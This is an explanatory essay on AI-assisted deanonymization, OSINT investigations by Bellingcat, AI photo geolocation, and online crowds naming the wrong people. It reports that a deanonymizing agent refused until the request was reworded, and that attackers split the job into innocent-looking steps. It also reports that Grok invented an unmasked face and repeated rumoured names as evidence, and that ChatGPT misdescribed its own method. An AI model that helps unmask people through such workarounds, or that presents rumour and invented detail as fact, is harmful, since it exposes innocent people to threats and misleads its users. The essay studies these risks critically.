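The Hacker News agent named the right person for 67 percent of the 338 accounts and the wrong person for 25 of them, or 7.4 percent. Every account had a match, so the experiment could not measure how often the agent wrongly names somebody for an account without one. The following estimates assume that it does so for 5 percent of unmatched accounts. If every account has a match, precision, the share of names that are right, is 90 percent, as in the experiment. If 1,000 of 10,000 accounts have a match, the agent produces 670 right names and 524 wrong ones, 450 of them for unmatched accounts, and precision falls to 56 percent. If only 100 of the 10,000 have a match, it produces 67 right names and about 500 wrong ones, and precision is 12 percent. To keep precision at 80 percent in that last case, the agent could name somebody for only about one unmatched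 account in 1,000.

Lermen and colleagues derive the same formula and reply that an attacker can demand more confidence before naming anyone. They ran a simpler version of the four-stage system, without its best calibration method, on 5,000 Reddit profiles that had a match and 5,000 that did not. With a strict enough threshold, it found about 9 percent of the matchable users at 90 percent precision, even when they set π to one in 10,000.

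That figure rests on very little data. In a million accounts with π at one in 10,000, 100 have a match and the attacker correctly names nine. Precision of 90 percent allows one wrong name among the other 999,900 accounts, a false-hit rate of about one in a million. A test with 5,000 unmatched profiles is too small to measure that rate. The system must have made no false hits at that threshold, since a single one would have cut the estimated precision to about 4 percent. But it could also have made none in 5,000 trials if the true rate were as high as six in 10,000, which would put 600 wrong names beside the nine right ones. The experiment shows that strict thresholds remove most false hits, but it cannot show that 90 percent of the names would be right when matches are so rare.

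The researchers also argue that false-hit rates should carry over to ordinary accounts, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess more wildly about them. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), a follow-up by Tianshi Li and a colleague, gives this some support. Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from the public details of real people and asked 15 configurations of language models to name the subjects. Professors were the easiest to identify. On average, the models confidently and correctly named 51 percent of them, and 90 percent of the confident names were right. For actors, the figures were 6 percent and 48 percent. Both groups had about six wrong confident names per 100 interviews, but the models identified so few actors correctly that wrong names made up about half of the total.

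### People who are trying to hide

The 338 Hacker News users had publicly linked their accounts to their identities. The researchers later removed the links, but the users had written their posts without trying to hide who they were. A reader raised this objection on LessWrong under the team's summary of the work, *Large scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, and the researchers concede much of it in their paper. Someone who keeps a separate account for a dangerous subject may never mention their employer there. The two halves of one Reddit history are also more alike than an official account and a secret one. Recall is therefore probably lower for careful people, but no experiment has measured by how much.

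The fullest check on real interviews found far fewer people. Wen and Li ran an agent on all 1,250 interviews in the Anthropic collection, most of them with workers outside science, and found 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. Their checks also showed that a single run can be unreliable. The agent initially linked 72 interviews to particular people. When the researchers repeated the search up to four times and kept only names that came up at least three times, 42 of the 72 remained, and a different method added one more. Some of the 30 discarded names may have been right, but a person who ran the agent only once would not have known which names were right. Wen and Li used a small, cheap model for most of this work, so a stronger one might find more matches.

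The researchers' artificial interviews, whose subjects they knew, gave much higher figures. The five best configurations each named between 47 and 48 percent of the subjects, and two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company monitoring them. The subjects came from a Reddit forum where people identify themselves and answer questions, so the rate is weak evidence about the general population. When a model had the right name in its search results but chose a different answer, it named a specific wrong person about four times in five.

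Some models can identify people without searching the web. In Wen and Li's tests, three open-weight models named 15 to 28 percent of the subjects from what they had absorbed in training. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Iyyer, November 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on one text at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates. The model identified who wrote 55 percent of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model could not have seen them in training. It also gave the right username for 69 percent of comments by very active Reddit users, although a username alone may not reveal a person's real name. Accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing the model had seen in training, so academics who publish constantly are at far greater risk from this method than people who rarely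 write online.

Lermen and colleagues relied mostly on what people disclosed, so a careful user could protect themselves by disclosing less. Iyyer's result makes that protection less certain, because a model that recognises an author from a single review may also be using their style and habits of argument, which are harder to leave out.

### Why the defences are weak

Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how fast anyone can download user data, detect automated scraping and restrict bulk exports. These measures would make it harder to attack a whole platform, but much of the data has already been copied. Their own Reddit experiments used publicly available comment archives, which new download limits would not affect.

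They expect less from AI companies. A company can train its models to refuse requests to unmask people and can watch for customers who try. But an attacker can split the job into steps that look like ordinary work, such as summarising a profile or ranking a list of candidates. In some of the team's tests, the agent refused until they made small changes to the wording of the request. No company monitors the use of open-weight models, and users can remove the models' safeguards.

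Wen and Li tested an instruction to protect privacy on 143 of their interviews. It cut the share of subjects whom the models named from 75 to 22 percent on average, a larger drop than any change to the text produced. But in 37 percent of the cases where a model withheld the name, the name had already appeared in its search results, and in 58 percent the answer still gave revealing details about the person. An attacker who controls the system can also leave the instruction out.

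Editing a text before publishing it gives some protection. After standard software blanked out names and places in the interviews, at least one model could still identify the subject in 85 percent of them, usually from an ordinary phrase about a job and a project. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the average success rate, but several models noticed the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and kept the right candidate. Rewriting can also disguise an author's style. In *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026), rewriting blog posts and reviews with a language model lowered the scores of programs that attribute authorship by 60 to 70 percent. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) also found that guided rewriting makes news articles harder to attribute. Neither kind of rewriting hides identifying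 facts, such as that the author is a paediatric nurse in a small town who keeps snakes, and removing every such fact may leave a user with little to write about.

### One target or a million

Once an attacker has a name, building a profile is also cheap. Chen and colleagues built an agent that starts from a full name and an affiliation and assembles a profile in ten minutes for less than $3, with over 90 percent of the facts correct. Paleka and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the February study, asked an agent intrusive questions about the families, relationships and whereabouts of consenting volunteers. It matched professional investigators at a cost of about $16, against nearly $300 for the investigators, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese press report whose title means that AI can now "unbox" everyone. The agent also wrote full dossiers for about $100 each. Of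 the 89 volunteers who read theirs, 27 percent thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them. In one dossier, the agent gave a home address it had worked out from a family's email domain.

AI tools give stalkers a skill that they could not have afforded before. One commenter on LessWrong wrote that language models give any nosy stranger "the eyes of a twitter mob". A stalker with one target also needs much less accuracy than a mass search does. Somebody who knows the victim can read the ten most likely accounts and recognise a turn of phrase or a story about a shared holiday, so a shortlist is almost as useful as a single match.

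A government that wants to unmask one user of a platform within its jurisdiction gains much less, since it can already subpoena the company for the account's records. It gains a great deal when the platform is abroad and ignores its orders, or when it wants to identify everyone who criticised a minister last month. At $1 to $4 per account, unmasking a million accounts would cost $1 million to $4 million, which is more than a stalker or most volunteer networks could afford but trivial for a state. Searching for many people at once also improves accuracy. The calibration method that worked best on the split Reddit histories compares hundreds or thousands of proposed matches with one another, so it doesn't help someone with a single target.

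Governments can also check the results more easily than anyone else. On the earlier assumptions, if one account in 100 has a true match, a search of a million accounts would produce about 6,700 right names and 50,000 wrong ones. A security service could compare the list with phone, tax and border records, or subpoena the platform about the names that interest it most. A volunteer group would have no such records, and if it published the whole list, most of the people it exposed would have had nothing to do with the posts.

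## Open-source investigators who check their work

Some small groups check a name before they publish it. The best known is Bellingcat, which the British blogger Eliot Higgins founded in July 2014. Its staff and volunteers practise open-source investigation (OSINT), establishing facts from publicly available material such as photographs, videos, maps and records. Courts and governments have confirmed several of their most serious findings. AI contributed almost nothing to the two cases that made Bellingcat well known.

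### The missile launcher

A missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Local people had photographed and filmed a Buk, a tracked vehicle that fires anti-aircraft missiles, on roads held by Russian-backed separatists. To use the pictures as evidence, investigators had to work out where and when each was taken and whether they all showed the same vehicle.

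An investigator can find where a picture was taken by matching permanent features in it, such as a shop or a bend in the road, with satellite or street-level imagery. Shadows help establish the time, because their direction and length depend on the sun's position. Bellingcat's *Origin of the Separatists' Buk* (2014) placed the launcher in the town of Snizhne, where its crew unloaded it about three hours before the crash. A later video showed the launcher driving through Luhansk with one missile missing. The report also traced it to a convoy that Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade had sent from Kursk towards the border that June.

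The middle digit of the Buk launcher's number was illegible, so the investigators called it 3x2. Bellingcat's *The lost digit* (2016) explains that even the full number would not have identified the launcher, because each of Russia's anti-aircraft brigades could have a Buk with that number. The convoy narrowed the search to one brigade. Later, a mechanic's photograph showed Buk 332 with its white digits, centre-of-gravity mark and transport marks in the same places as on the launcher filmed in Russia in June and in Ukraine in July. Ukrinform's *MH17 crash* reports that the investigators used a picture uploaded by a cadet to place the mechanic in the brigade's vehicle yard.

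The official Joint Investigation Team, made up of police and prosecutors from five countries, compared the two sets of images and found seven matching "fingerprints". It blamed the launcher that Bellingcat had already identified as 332, RFE/RL reported. The two groups used the same videos, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it sounds. A Dutch trial tested the findings about the launch site and the weapon against much more evidence. The Hague District Court's *summary of the day in court 17 november 2022 judgment* (2022) lists intercepted phone calls, phone mast data, satellite images and a protected witness alongside the pictures of the launcher. The judges thought it "inconceivable" that anybody had fabricated so much evidence, according to NL Times' *Court* (2022). No volunteer could have obtained the intercepted calls, or the missile fragments found in the victims' bodies.

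The court convicted three men in absentia of murder and acquitted a fourth. All four had worked with the separatists, and none was in the launcher's crew. Bellingcat had also looked for the crew, though the evidence was weaker. The launcher's number suggested it belonged to the brigade's third battalion, but most of the convoy's vehicles came from the second. Bellingcat's *MH17* (2016) therefore gave "partially anonymized" details of 14 officers of the second battalion and identified the brigade's commander in full. Official investigators stopped work in 2023 without enough evidence to charge any of the crew.

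### From a false passport to a name

In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. British prosecutors charged two Russians who had travelled as Ruslan Boshirov and Alexander Petrov. That September Bellingcat and The Insider, an independent Russian news site, identified "Boshirov" as Anatoliy Chepiga, a colonel in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that they relied on leaked files, including passport files with old photographs. "Petrov" was harder to identify, and Bellingcat's *Full report* (2018) describes the steps of the search in order, including the dead ends.

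The investigators had Petrov's passport photograph, security camera pictures, his interview with the state broadcaster RT, and the passport file for his false identity. Reverse image searches found nothing. He did not appear in group photographs from Chepiga's military school or unit, and nobody registered at Chepiga's old address matched him.

The investigators then guessed that the GRU had changed as little as possible when it created the man's cover identity. Another of its undercover officers, Eduard Shishmakov, had become "Shirokov" but kept his first name, birth date and birthplace. The passport file mentioned an earlier passport from St Petersburg, so the investigators searched leaked lists of that city's residents, vehicle owners and phone subscribers for an Alexander Yevgeniyevich born on 13 July 1979. They found one, surnamed Mishkin, who had lived opposite the Military Medical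 Academy.

This match was weaker evidence than it looks. St Petersburg has roughly five million people, so about 80 men there share any one birth date. If one man in ten is called Alexander and one in thirty has a father called Yevgeny, there is about a one in four chance that an unrelated man fits all three details. Bellingcat treated the name as a hypothesis and kept looking.

A Moscow phone listing under the same full name led to a 2013 car insurance record for a Volvo. The car came from St Petersburg and passed in September 2013 to someone in the Moscow district where the GRU has its headquarters. The investigators still thought this inconclusive, but a 2014 insurance database, for sale on a Russian website, convinced them. The owner's birth date matched, and the address was the GRU's headquarters.

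Bellingcat then wrote to hundreds of the academy's graduates without mentioning Petrov. Most did not reply, but one remembered Mishkin and had recognised him in the RT interview. A source supplied a scan of Mishkin's 2001 passport, and its number, date and issuing office matched records in three leaked databases. Professor Ugail, who studies face comparison at the University of Bradford, concluded that the passport photograph and Petrov's showed the same man. A reporter from The Insider also went to Loyga, a northern village with about a thousand residents and no road out, where people recognised the suspect as "our local boy".

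Bellingcat published on 9 October 2018. The British government already knew both men's real identities, according to a Reuters report cited in DW's *Bellingcat identifies Skripal poisoning suspect* (2018), but had not made them public. The EU imposed sanctions on both under their real names in January 2019, and British police confirmed the names in 2021.

### Rules for checking

Two records confirm each other only if a mistake in one would not reappear in the other. A hundred reposts of a video count as one video, and two leaked databases may both have copied the same wrong entry. The villagers of Loyga and the car insurer did not get their information from the same source.

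Investigators also archive what they find, because people delete posts that attract attention. In 2020, the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, issued a set of standards called the Berkeley Protocol. Under the protocol, investigators should keep the original file, a record of when and how they collected it, and a hash, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

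In *The truth belongs to everyone. Help us find it*, Bellingcat promises to publish its method with every finding so that outsiders can look for mistakes, and they have found some. In 2015 Bellingcat argued, partly using error level analysis, that Russia's Defence Ministry had doctored satellite pictures about MH17. The technique compares compression levels across an image. Jens Kriese, a German specialist in image forensics, told Der Spiegel that it was too subjective to prove manipulation. He could make that objection because Bellingcat had published its method.

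Bellingcat also says that it never uses anonymous sources, but it did in 2018, when both the graduate and the person who supplied Mishkin's passport were anonymous. Readers of that report could follow every step, but they could not repeat the ones that needed the passport scan or the leaked databases.

### Leaked and bought records

Insurance databases sold on a Russian website are "publicly available" only in a loose sense, because somebody leaked or stole them. Bellingcat's use of such data has divided people who otherwise admire its work. Its defenders can point out that Russia would never answer a lawful request about its own undercover officers, and that prosecutors had already charged the men with attempted murder.

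Buyers of such data, however, support a trade that also serves stalkers and fraudsters. Most of the people in the databases have nothing to do with any investigation. Bellingcat looked up the online profiles of more than 30 people because they had lived in the same building as Mishkin. The published report also describes a flat registered to his wife and daughters and a photograph that his grandmother treasures. These details supported a claim that he had received a state award but were not needed to identify him. The public interest in identifying a suspected poisoner does not obviously justify publishing details about his relatives.

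The people who supply the records also run a risk. After the first Skripal reports, the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, cracked down on people it suspected of leaking passport files. Bellingcat stopped asking its contacts for Mishkin's file because a request would have endangered them.

### Placing photographs with AI

Geolocation means working out where somebody took a photograph. A person can usually check a proposed location within minutes by comparing the photograph with satellite images. Finding a location to check can take days, and language models now do much of that search.

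In a 2023 test published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, Bellingcat found that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could imitate investigators' reasoning but could not work out on its own where pictures were taken. In June 2025, Bellingcat gave 25 of its staff's travel photographs to 20 language models and to Google Lens, an ordinary reverse image search. A few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Lens and the other models did worse, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025).

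Two months later Bellingcat repeated the test with 24 models and the 20 photographs it had not yet published, and graded each answer from 0 to 10. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Google's AI Mode came first. AI Mode was the only model to recognise the Dutch beach of Noordwijk, where a Ferris wheel stands behind the dunes. Most older models had chosen another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel, and OpenAI's new GPT-5 chose France. GPT-5 did worse overall than the o4-mini-high model it replaced, and most of the models made something up at least once.

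Bellingcat's third round, in October 2026, used 52 unpublished photographs, many of them harder, and asked for a single set of coordinates. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, scored the answers in two ways. One comes from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of street photographs. Stanford researchers worked out its formula, in which d is the error in kilometres:

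score = 5000 × e^(−d/1492.7)

An answer 2,000 km from the true location earns about 1,300 points, and one 200 km away earns about 4,370. An answer 5 km away earns 4,983 and one 500 metres away earns 4,998, so the score hardly distinguishes an answer in the right town from one on the right street. Bellingcat therefore added a logarithmic score, in which cutting the error from 5 km to 500 metres counts as much as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km.

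Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photographs within a kilometre of the correct location, and the leaders placed more than half within 25 km. Nearly all the models gave coordinates for nearly every picture, whereas a face search can be set to return nothing when no match is close enough. Users of these models therefore get little warning when an answer is a guess.

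Anthropic had run a much larger test in September, and called its best models close to superhuman at identifying where outdoor photographs were taken. Its paper *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes how models estimated where 6,000 geotagged Flickr photographs were taken without using search or other tools.

| Model or players | Median error | Placed within 1 km |
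|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr's top 0.01% of players | 151 km | not given |

The comparison is rough because the players saw different pictures, all from Google Street View, and could turn and move within the scene. Even the best model missed by more than a kilometre on three photographs in four. But Kimi K3 placed one in six within a kilometre, and because its weights are open, a stalker could run it without being monitored. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* lists doxxing and covert surveillance among the risks, and notes that removing the GPS data from a photograph no longer hides where it was taken.

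Models that can search the web do better on some pictures. In November 2026 fact-checkers at The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, gave six tools ten photographs from colleagues' phones, each taken in a different country. The free version of ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 km, compared with 259 km for Gemini and 420 km for DeepSeek, but it missed by more than 25 km on three of the ten pictures. The photograph the fact-checkers considered easiest showed a street beside the Los Angeles Hall of Justice, with a legible bus stop sign, and Gemini placed it in Japan. The fact-checkers ran each tool only once, so chance may explain some of the ranking.

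Accuracy also depends on where a picture was taken and what it shows. *From Pixels to Places* (2025), a benchmark study, found that models do better in richer regions and on cities and landmarks. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested 25 models and found them poor on generic street views but 61 percent accurate on pictures resembling social media posts. Tools with this pattern are more useful for tracking down a tourist than for documenting a massacre in a poor rural district.

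### What AI changes in the checking

Investigators can use AI to sort material before a person looks at it. Geo-Sleuth, an open-source tool in The Paper's test, reads any text in a picture, runs a reverse image search and ranks possible locations by comparing the picture with satellite and street-level images. A language model then examines only the top few. Models can also translate a shop sign or a soldier's post, but a fluent reader still has to check any translation that an accusation depends on.

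Higgins compared the change to swapping a hand whisk for an electric one, "just the same job done quicker", in a remark reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). The comparison fits geolocation, where a person can check the answer on a map, but it fits less well when an investigator has to publish how the answer was found. In The Paper's test, ChatGPT listed map tools in its account of its method but, when asked, replied that it had not used them. Researchers at Georgia Tech, who worked with the reigning GeoGuessr world champion, found that models come close to top players in accuracy but explain their reasoning poorly. An investigator therefore has to rebuild the argument from the visible evidence and publish that.

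The Tow Center for Digital Journalism found chatbots better at identifying where a photograph was taken than when or by whom, according to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*. Early mistakes also tended to carry through the rest of the answer. Chatbots are also unreliable at judging whether a picture is real. When the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fakes in circulation, multiple models repeated false claims even after Full Fact had published its corrections.

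Because of AI-made pictures, investigators must now check that a scene happened at all before they ask where it happened. These pictures also make the quantity of evidence a weaker sign that it is real. The Dutch judges doubted that anyone could have fabricated so much evidence about MH17, and in 2014 the pictures alone justified that doubt. Today somebody could generate dozens of pictures of a launcher in an afternoon, though it would still be hard to make them agree with real shadows, phone records and metal fragments. *Turning OSINV inside the machine* (Di Salvo, 2026) describes how some investigators now trace the bot networks and AI systems that produce the fakes.

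### What exposure achieved

Bellingcat can identify people, but it relies on states to punish them. Most of its targets have so far escaped prison. Euronews (2022) reported that when the Dutch court gave its verdict, the MH17 defendants were believed to be in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens and denies involvement. One of the three convicted men, Igor Girkin, has since gone to prison in Russia, but for extremism, after he criticized President Putin's handling of the war in Ukraine. Chepiga and Mishkin have never stood trial.

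Exposure has still had consequences for Russia. Officers whose faces and real names are public can hardly work undercover abroad again. In 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for shooting down MH17. According to FlightGlobal, the judges did not need to decide who had fired the missile, because Russia was responsible for the actions of both its own soldiers and the separatists. The ruling relied on evidence from the Dutch government, so open-source investigators deserve only part of the credit.

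Investigators also depend on governments for data. In October 2026, the European Space Agency's free satellite images of Gaza and parts of the West Bank were reaching the public 24 hours late (Williams, 2026, *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*). The delay does little harm to a study of last year's destruction, but it slows anyone trying to show what an army did earlier the same day.

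Russia's security services first contacted many of Mishkin's fellow graduates and told them not to reveal his identity. Russia labelled Bellingcat a "foreign agent" in 2021 and an "undesirable" organisation in 2022, which made it a crime for Russians to take part in its work. Later that year it put Christo Grozev, who had led the Skripal research, on its wanted list. Grozev left his home in Vienna in 2023 after a warning that he was not safe there. In 2025 a London court jailed six Bulgarians for spying for Russia. They had followed Grozev and Roman Dobrokhotov, the editor of The Insider, across Europe, and the ring's leaders had discussed kidnapping or killing the two men.

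## Online crowds that named the wrong person

Bellingcat's investigators wrote to hundreds of a man's fellow graduates before they published his name. Nobody in the crowd that gathers online after a bombing or a shooting is responsible for such checks. Anyone can post a guess, and readers who see it reposted often enough may take it for fact.

### Boston, April 2013

Two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013. The next day Reddit users opened a forum called r/findbostonbombers, which had more than 3,000 members by 17 April, according to *Sunil Tripathi*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. Members searched photographs of the spectators for people who looked suspicious, tried to track them down and sent their findings to the police, according to IBTimes UK's *Boston Marathon Bombings*. Alexis Madrigal, an Atlantic journalist who followed the forum, said that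 in practice members looked for people with backpacks and "people who might look like a terrorist".

Such a search was almost bound to accuse innocent people. If the photographs showed 10,000 spectators and users picked out 1 percent of them, including both bombers, 98 of the 100 people they picked would be innocent. Reddit users did worse. When the FBI published pictures of its two suspects at 5 p.m. on 18 April, neither man had turned up in Reddit's searches, the New Statesman (2013) reported.

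The FBI released the pictures partly to curb the rumours, according to Public Radio East (2013). Investigators had been spending time on the crowd's false suspects, and Madrigal thought this was disrupting their work. But within hours of the release, the crowd had matched one of the two faces to the wrong man.

Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University, had been missing for a month. Some people thought he looked like one of the men in the FBI's pictures. That night a Reddit user linked to reports of his disappearance and asked whether he was "Marathon Bomber #2". Then somebody tweeted that the Boston police had named Tripathi as one of two suspects.

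Nobody on the police radio had mentioned Tripathi. Many Reddit users were listening to it that night and typing out what they heard. CJR's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015) explains that an officer had read out a surname, in a matter unrelated to the bombing, and spelled its first letter as "M as in Mike". The tweet turned this into a suspect called Mike.

Reporters at Politico, BuzzFeed and Newsweek retweeted Sunil Tripathi's name, according to Poynter. Others phoned his family, including journalists from AP, CNN, Bloomberg and Reuters. His sister Sangeeta had 58 missed calls between three and four in the morning. Their mother kept wanting to answer in case it was Sunil. The family took down the Facebook page they had been using to look for him because people were posting abuse on it.

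The FBI named the real suspects, the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, on the morning of 19 April, so the accusation went uncorrected for less than a day. On 23 April the university's rowing crew found Tripathi's body in the water at a Providence park. He had killed himself on 16 March, a month before the bombing.

Reddit's general manager apologised to the family, privately and then in public, for activity that had fuelled "online witch hunts and dangerous speculation", as quoted in The Aerogram's *Reddit Officially Apologizes to Sunil Tripathi’s Family*. Some people on the forum had tried to prevent it. Marcus DiPaola, a freelance photojournalist, had posted a short guide to journalistic ethics there, which listed the names of suspects, victims and bystanders among the things not to share.

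The Boston crowd named the wrong man without using AI. It relied on a resemblance between two young men and a false report that the police had confirmed the identification. Professional journalists repeated the report, which made it seem better founded than it was.

### Minneapolis, January 2026

On 7 January 2026 an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good, aged 37, in her car in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed the shooting, but the agent wore a mask. In 2013 the crowd could do little until the FBI gave it faces to work with, but this time users of the social network X used AI to generate one. They uploaded stills from the videos and asked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, to "unmask" the agent. Grok returned pictures of a bare-faced man in the same tactical gear. One post with such a picture drew more than a million views, according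 to Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026).

In *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2026) pointed out that the man was smiling in some versions of the picture and held his phone differently in others. A reader who saw only one version could not notice these differences. When Gizmodo gave one of the fakes to a second chatbot, Google's Gemini, it answered that the image was "likely a real photograph, not AI-generated".

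By the end of the day, people were attaching a name to the face. A Facebook post dated 7 January carried one of the generated pictures, called the agent Steve Grove, and gave the county prosecutor's telephone number so that readers could demand charges. In a fact check for Lead Stories, *Steve Grove Is NOT The Name Of The ICE Agent*, Thompson (2026) could not find out how the name had become attached to the shooting, and neither could NPR or PolitiFact.

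The best explanation came from Renée DiResta, who studies disinformation and thought that users had probably run the invented face through an image search, which led them to a real man of that name. According to Tuquero, Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, does resemble the man in the generated pictures, which supports her explanation. But nobody has published a search that produced his name. Gizmodo suggested that the name may have come from the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, the main newspaper in the city where the shooting took place, who is also called Steve Grove. Both could be true if a face search supplied the name and the local publisher made it seem to fit.

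The crowd went after both men. The gun shop owner woke on 8 January to find his personal and business Facebook pages full of accusations. He had never been to Minnesota or worked for ICE. He told a local paper that he had "20 inches of hair" on his head, which would have ruled him out for anyone who checked. People threatened him and his family. Meta then removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal, so he lost his easiest way to tell people they were wrong.

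*False Identification of ICE Shooter as "Steve Grove" Targets Unrelated Individuals* (Hillis, 2026) quotes a newsletter in which the publisher described how he was treated. One post proposed finding "his address and whole history", and thousands more posts followed. His newspaper called this a "coordinated online disinformation campaign" but gave no evidence of coordination, and the Boston case shows that a false name can spread this fast without coordination. Even after the press had named the right man, people accused the Star Tribune of covering up for its publisher, and some called for a boycott.

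Reporters identified the agent by matching an official's statement to court records. Hours after the shooting, Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said without naming the agent that a driver had dragged him with a car in an earlier incident. There had been such a case in June 2025 in Bloomington, a Minneapolis suburb, and a jury had convicted the driver in December. The indictment left out the injured officer's name, but he appears as Jonathan Ross in the hospital photographs, the witness list and the jury instructions. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Star Tribune identifies ICE agent who fatally shot woman in Minneapolis* (2026) used these records and a law enforcement source who confirmed the name. Michigan Public (2026) reported that NPR reached the same name by comparing court records with Noem's details.

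Both newsrooms used Noem's clue and the same court case, so the Star Tribune's source was the more independent check. On 8 January the department confirmed that the man who shot Good was the officer from Bloomington, which left little doubt. It would not confirm his name, and its spokeswoman said the newspaper should be "absolutely ashamed" and should delete the story. Minnesota normally publishes the names of state and local officers who shoot somebody, but the law does not cover federal agents, so the crowd had much more to guess about than it otherwise would have.

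### Why AI cannot recover a covered face

A mask covered the agent's nose, mouth and jaw, so no processing of the picture can recover them. An image generator asked to remove the mask fills the gap with a lower face that is likely given the eyes and forehead, based on the very large number of pictures it was trained on. Engineers call this inpainting. Many people with roughly the same eyes and forehead have different mouths and chins, so the result is one of many plausible faces, but it looks as sharp as the real parts of the picture.

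Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement "has a tendency to hallucinate facial details" (Brumfiel 2026, *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*). Two months later, Cooper and Farid (2026) measured the problem in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*.

Researchers took photographs of 400 people, cut away everything below the bridge of the nose and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to complete the faces. They gave Grok only 80 of the photographs, by hand, because it had no interface for doing this in bulk. They used a face recognition network to score how closely each completed face matched the original. On average, two ordinary photographs of the same person scored 0.71, and photographs of two different people of the same sex and race scored 0.04. The completed faces averaged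 0.34 for ChatGPT, 0.51 for Grok and 0.52 for Gemini.

In one respect, those scores probably make the method look better than it is, because the generated picture kept the original's pose and lighting. But cutting away half the face is harsher than a mask, which at least follows the shape of the jaw. So Cooper and Farid also took press photographs of 91 US senators in medical masks, had ChatGPT and Gemini remove the masks, and compared the results with the senators' official portraits. They counted, at several thresholds, how often the network failed to recognise the senator. The table's last column multiplies each false match rate by a billion faces, as in the earlier face search estimates.

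| False match rate | Senators the software failed to recognise | Wrong faces expected from a billion photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28.6% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 52.3% | 1,000 |

With two real photographs of the same person, the failure rate was below 0.01 percent even at the strictest of these thresholds. A second recognition network did slightly better on the unmasked faces, with a 44.5 percent failure rate at the strictest threshold. Senators may also be an easy case. Many portraits of them are online, so a generator may have been trained on them, which is less likely for a deportation officer.

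Repeating the request gives a different face. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask one senator 100 times, and the scores comparing each result with the real portrait ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. Someone who runs the tool several times and keeps the most convincing picture cannot tell which one is closest to the person's real face.

The unmasked faces scored several times the 0.04 or so that a random stranger scores, so Gizmodo went too far in judging an unmasked picture about as useful as a random photograph from the internet. Presumably much of the likeness comes from the eyes and forehead, which the generator was given. An investigator with a list of five possible agents might do better than chance with such a picture, but could instead compare the visible half of the face directly with the five agents' photographs. With no list and a billion faces to search, the invented half steers the search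 towards strangers who happen to have that mouth and chin.

Crowds had made the same mistake before. In September 2025 the FBI published security camera pictures of the man who shot the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and people used AI to sharpen them. Cooper and Farid say the facial features in one widely shared version were almost entirely fabricated. When police arrested a suspect, some people were confused because his police photograph looked nothing like that version. In the same month others tried to enhance a grainy photograph of President Trump, and the software added a large lump to his head. Gizmodo pointed out that the software had not made the American flag on his hat more accurate either. Anyone could see that error by comparing the flag with a real one, which isn't possible when the detail in question is a stranger's face.

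### Southampton, June 2026

The false identifications in Southampton began with a genuine photograph. In December 2025 Vickrum Digwa stabbed Henry Nowak, an 18-year-old student, and told the police who arrived that he himself was the victim of a racist attack. Officers handcuffed Nowak as he lay dying. A court sentenced Digwa to life imprisonment on 1 June 2026, and that night Hampshire police released footage in which Nowak says he has been stabbed and an officer answers "I don't think you have mate". The force did not name the officers. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, the police watchdog, was still investigating their conduct.

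Names appeared online anyway, two of them with a picture of Christi Hill and a former colleague. The picture seems to have come from old articles about their nomination for a police bravery award, according to Full Fact's *Incorrect names for police officers involved in Henry Nowak arrest circulate online*. Hill had left the force in April 2024, about twenty months before Nowak died. It is unknown who first connected the picture with the footage.

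Grok then repeated the names to people who asked. One of its posts said that "Public reports and identifications in the Henry Nowak bodycam footage name" Hill and her former colleague, and that a third officer was unidentified. The post has since disappeared, but *Ex-police officer falsely identified by Grok in Henry Nowak arrest* (2026), a Sky News report carried by V2 Radio, preserved the wording. The "public reports" were presumably posts by people making the same mistake, because no official body had named anyone. Someone who had seen the rumour and asked Grok about it would have got the same rumour back, presented as a summary of evidence.

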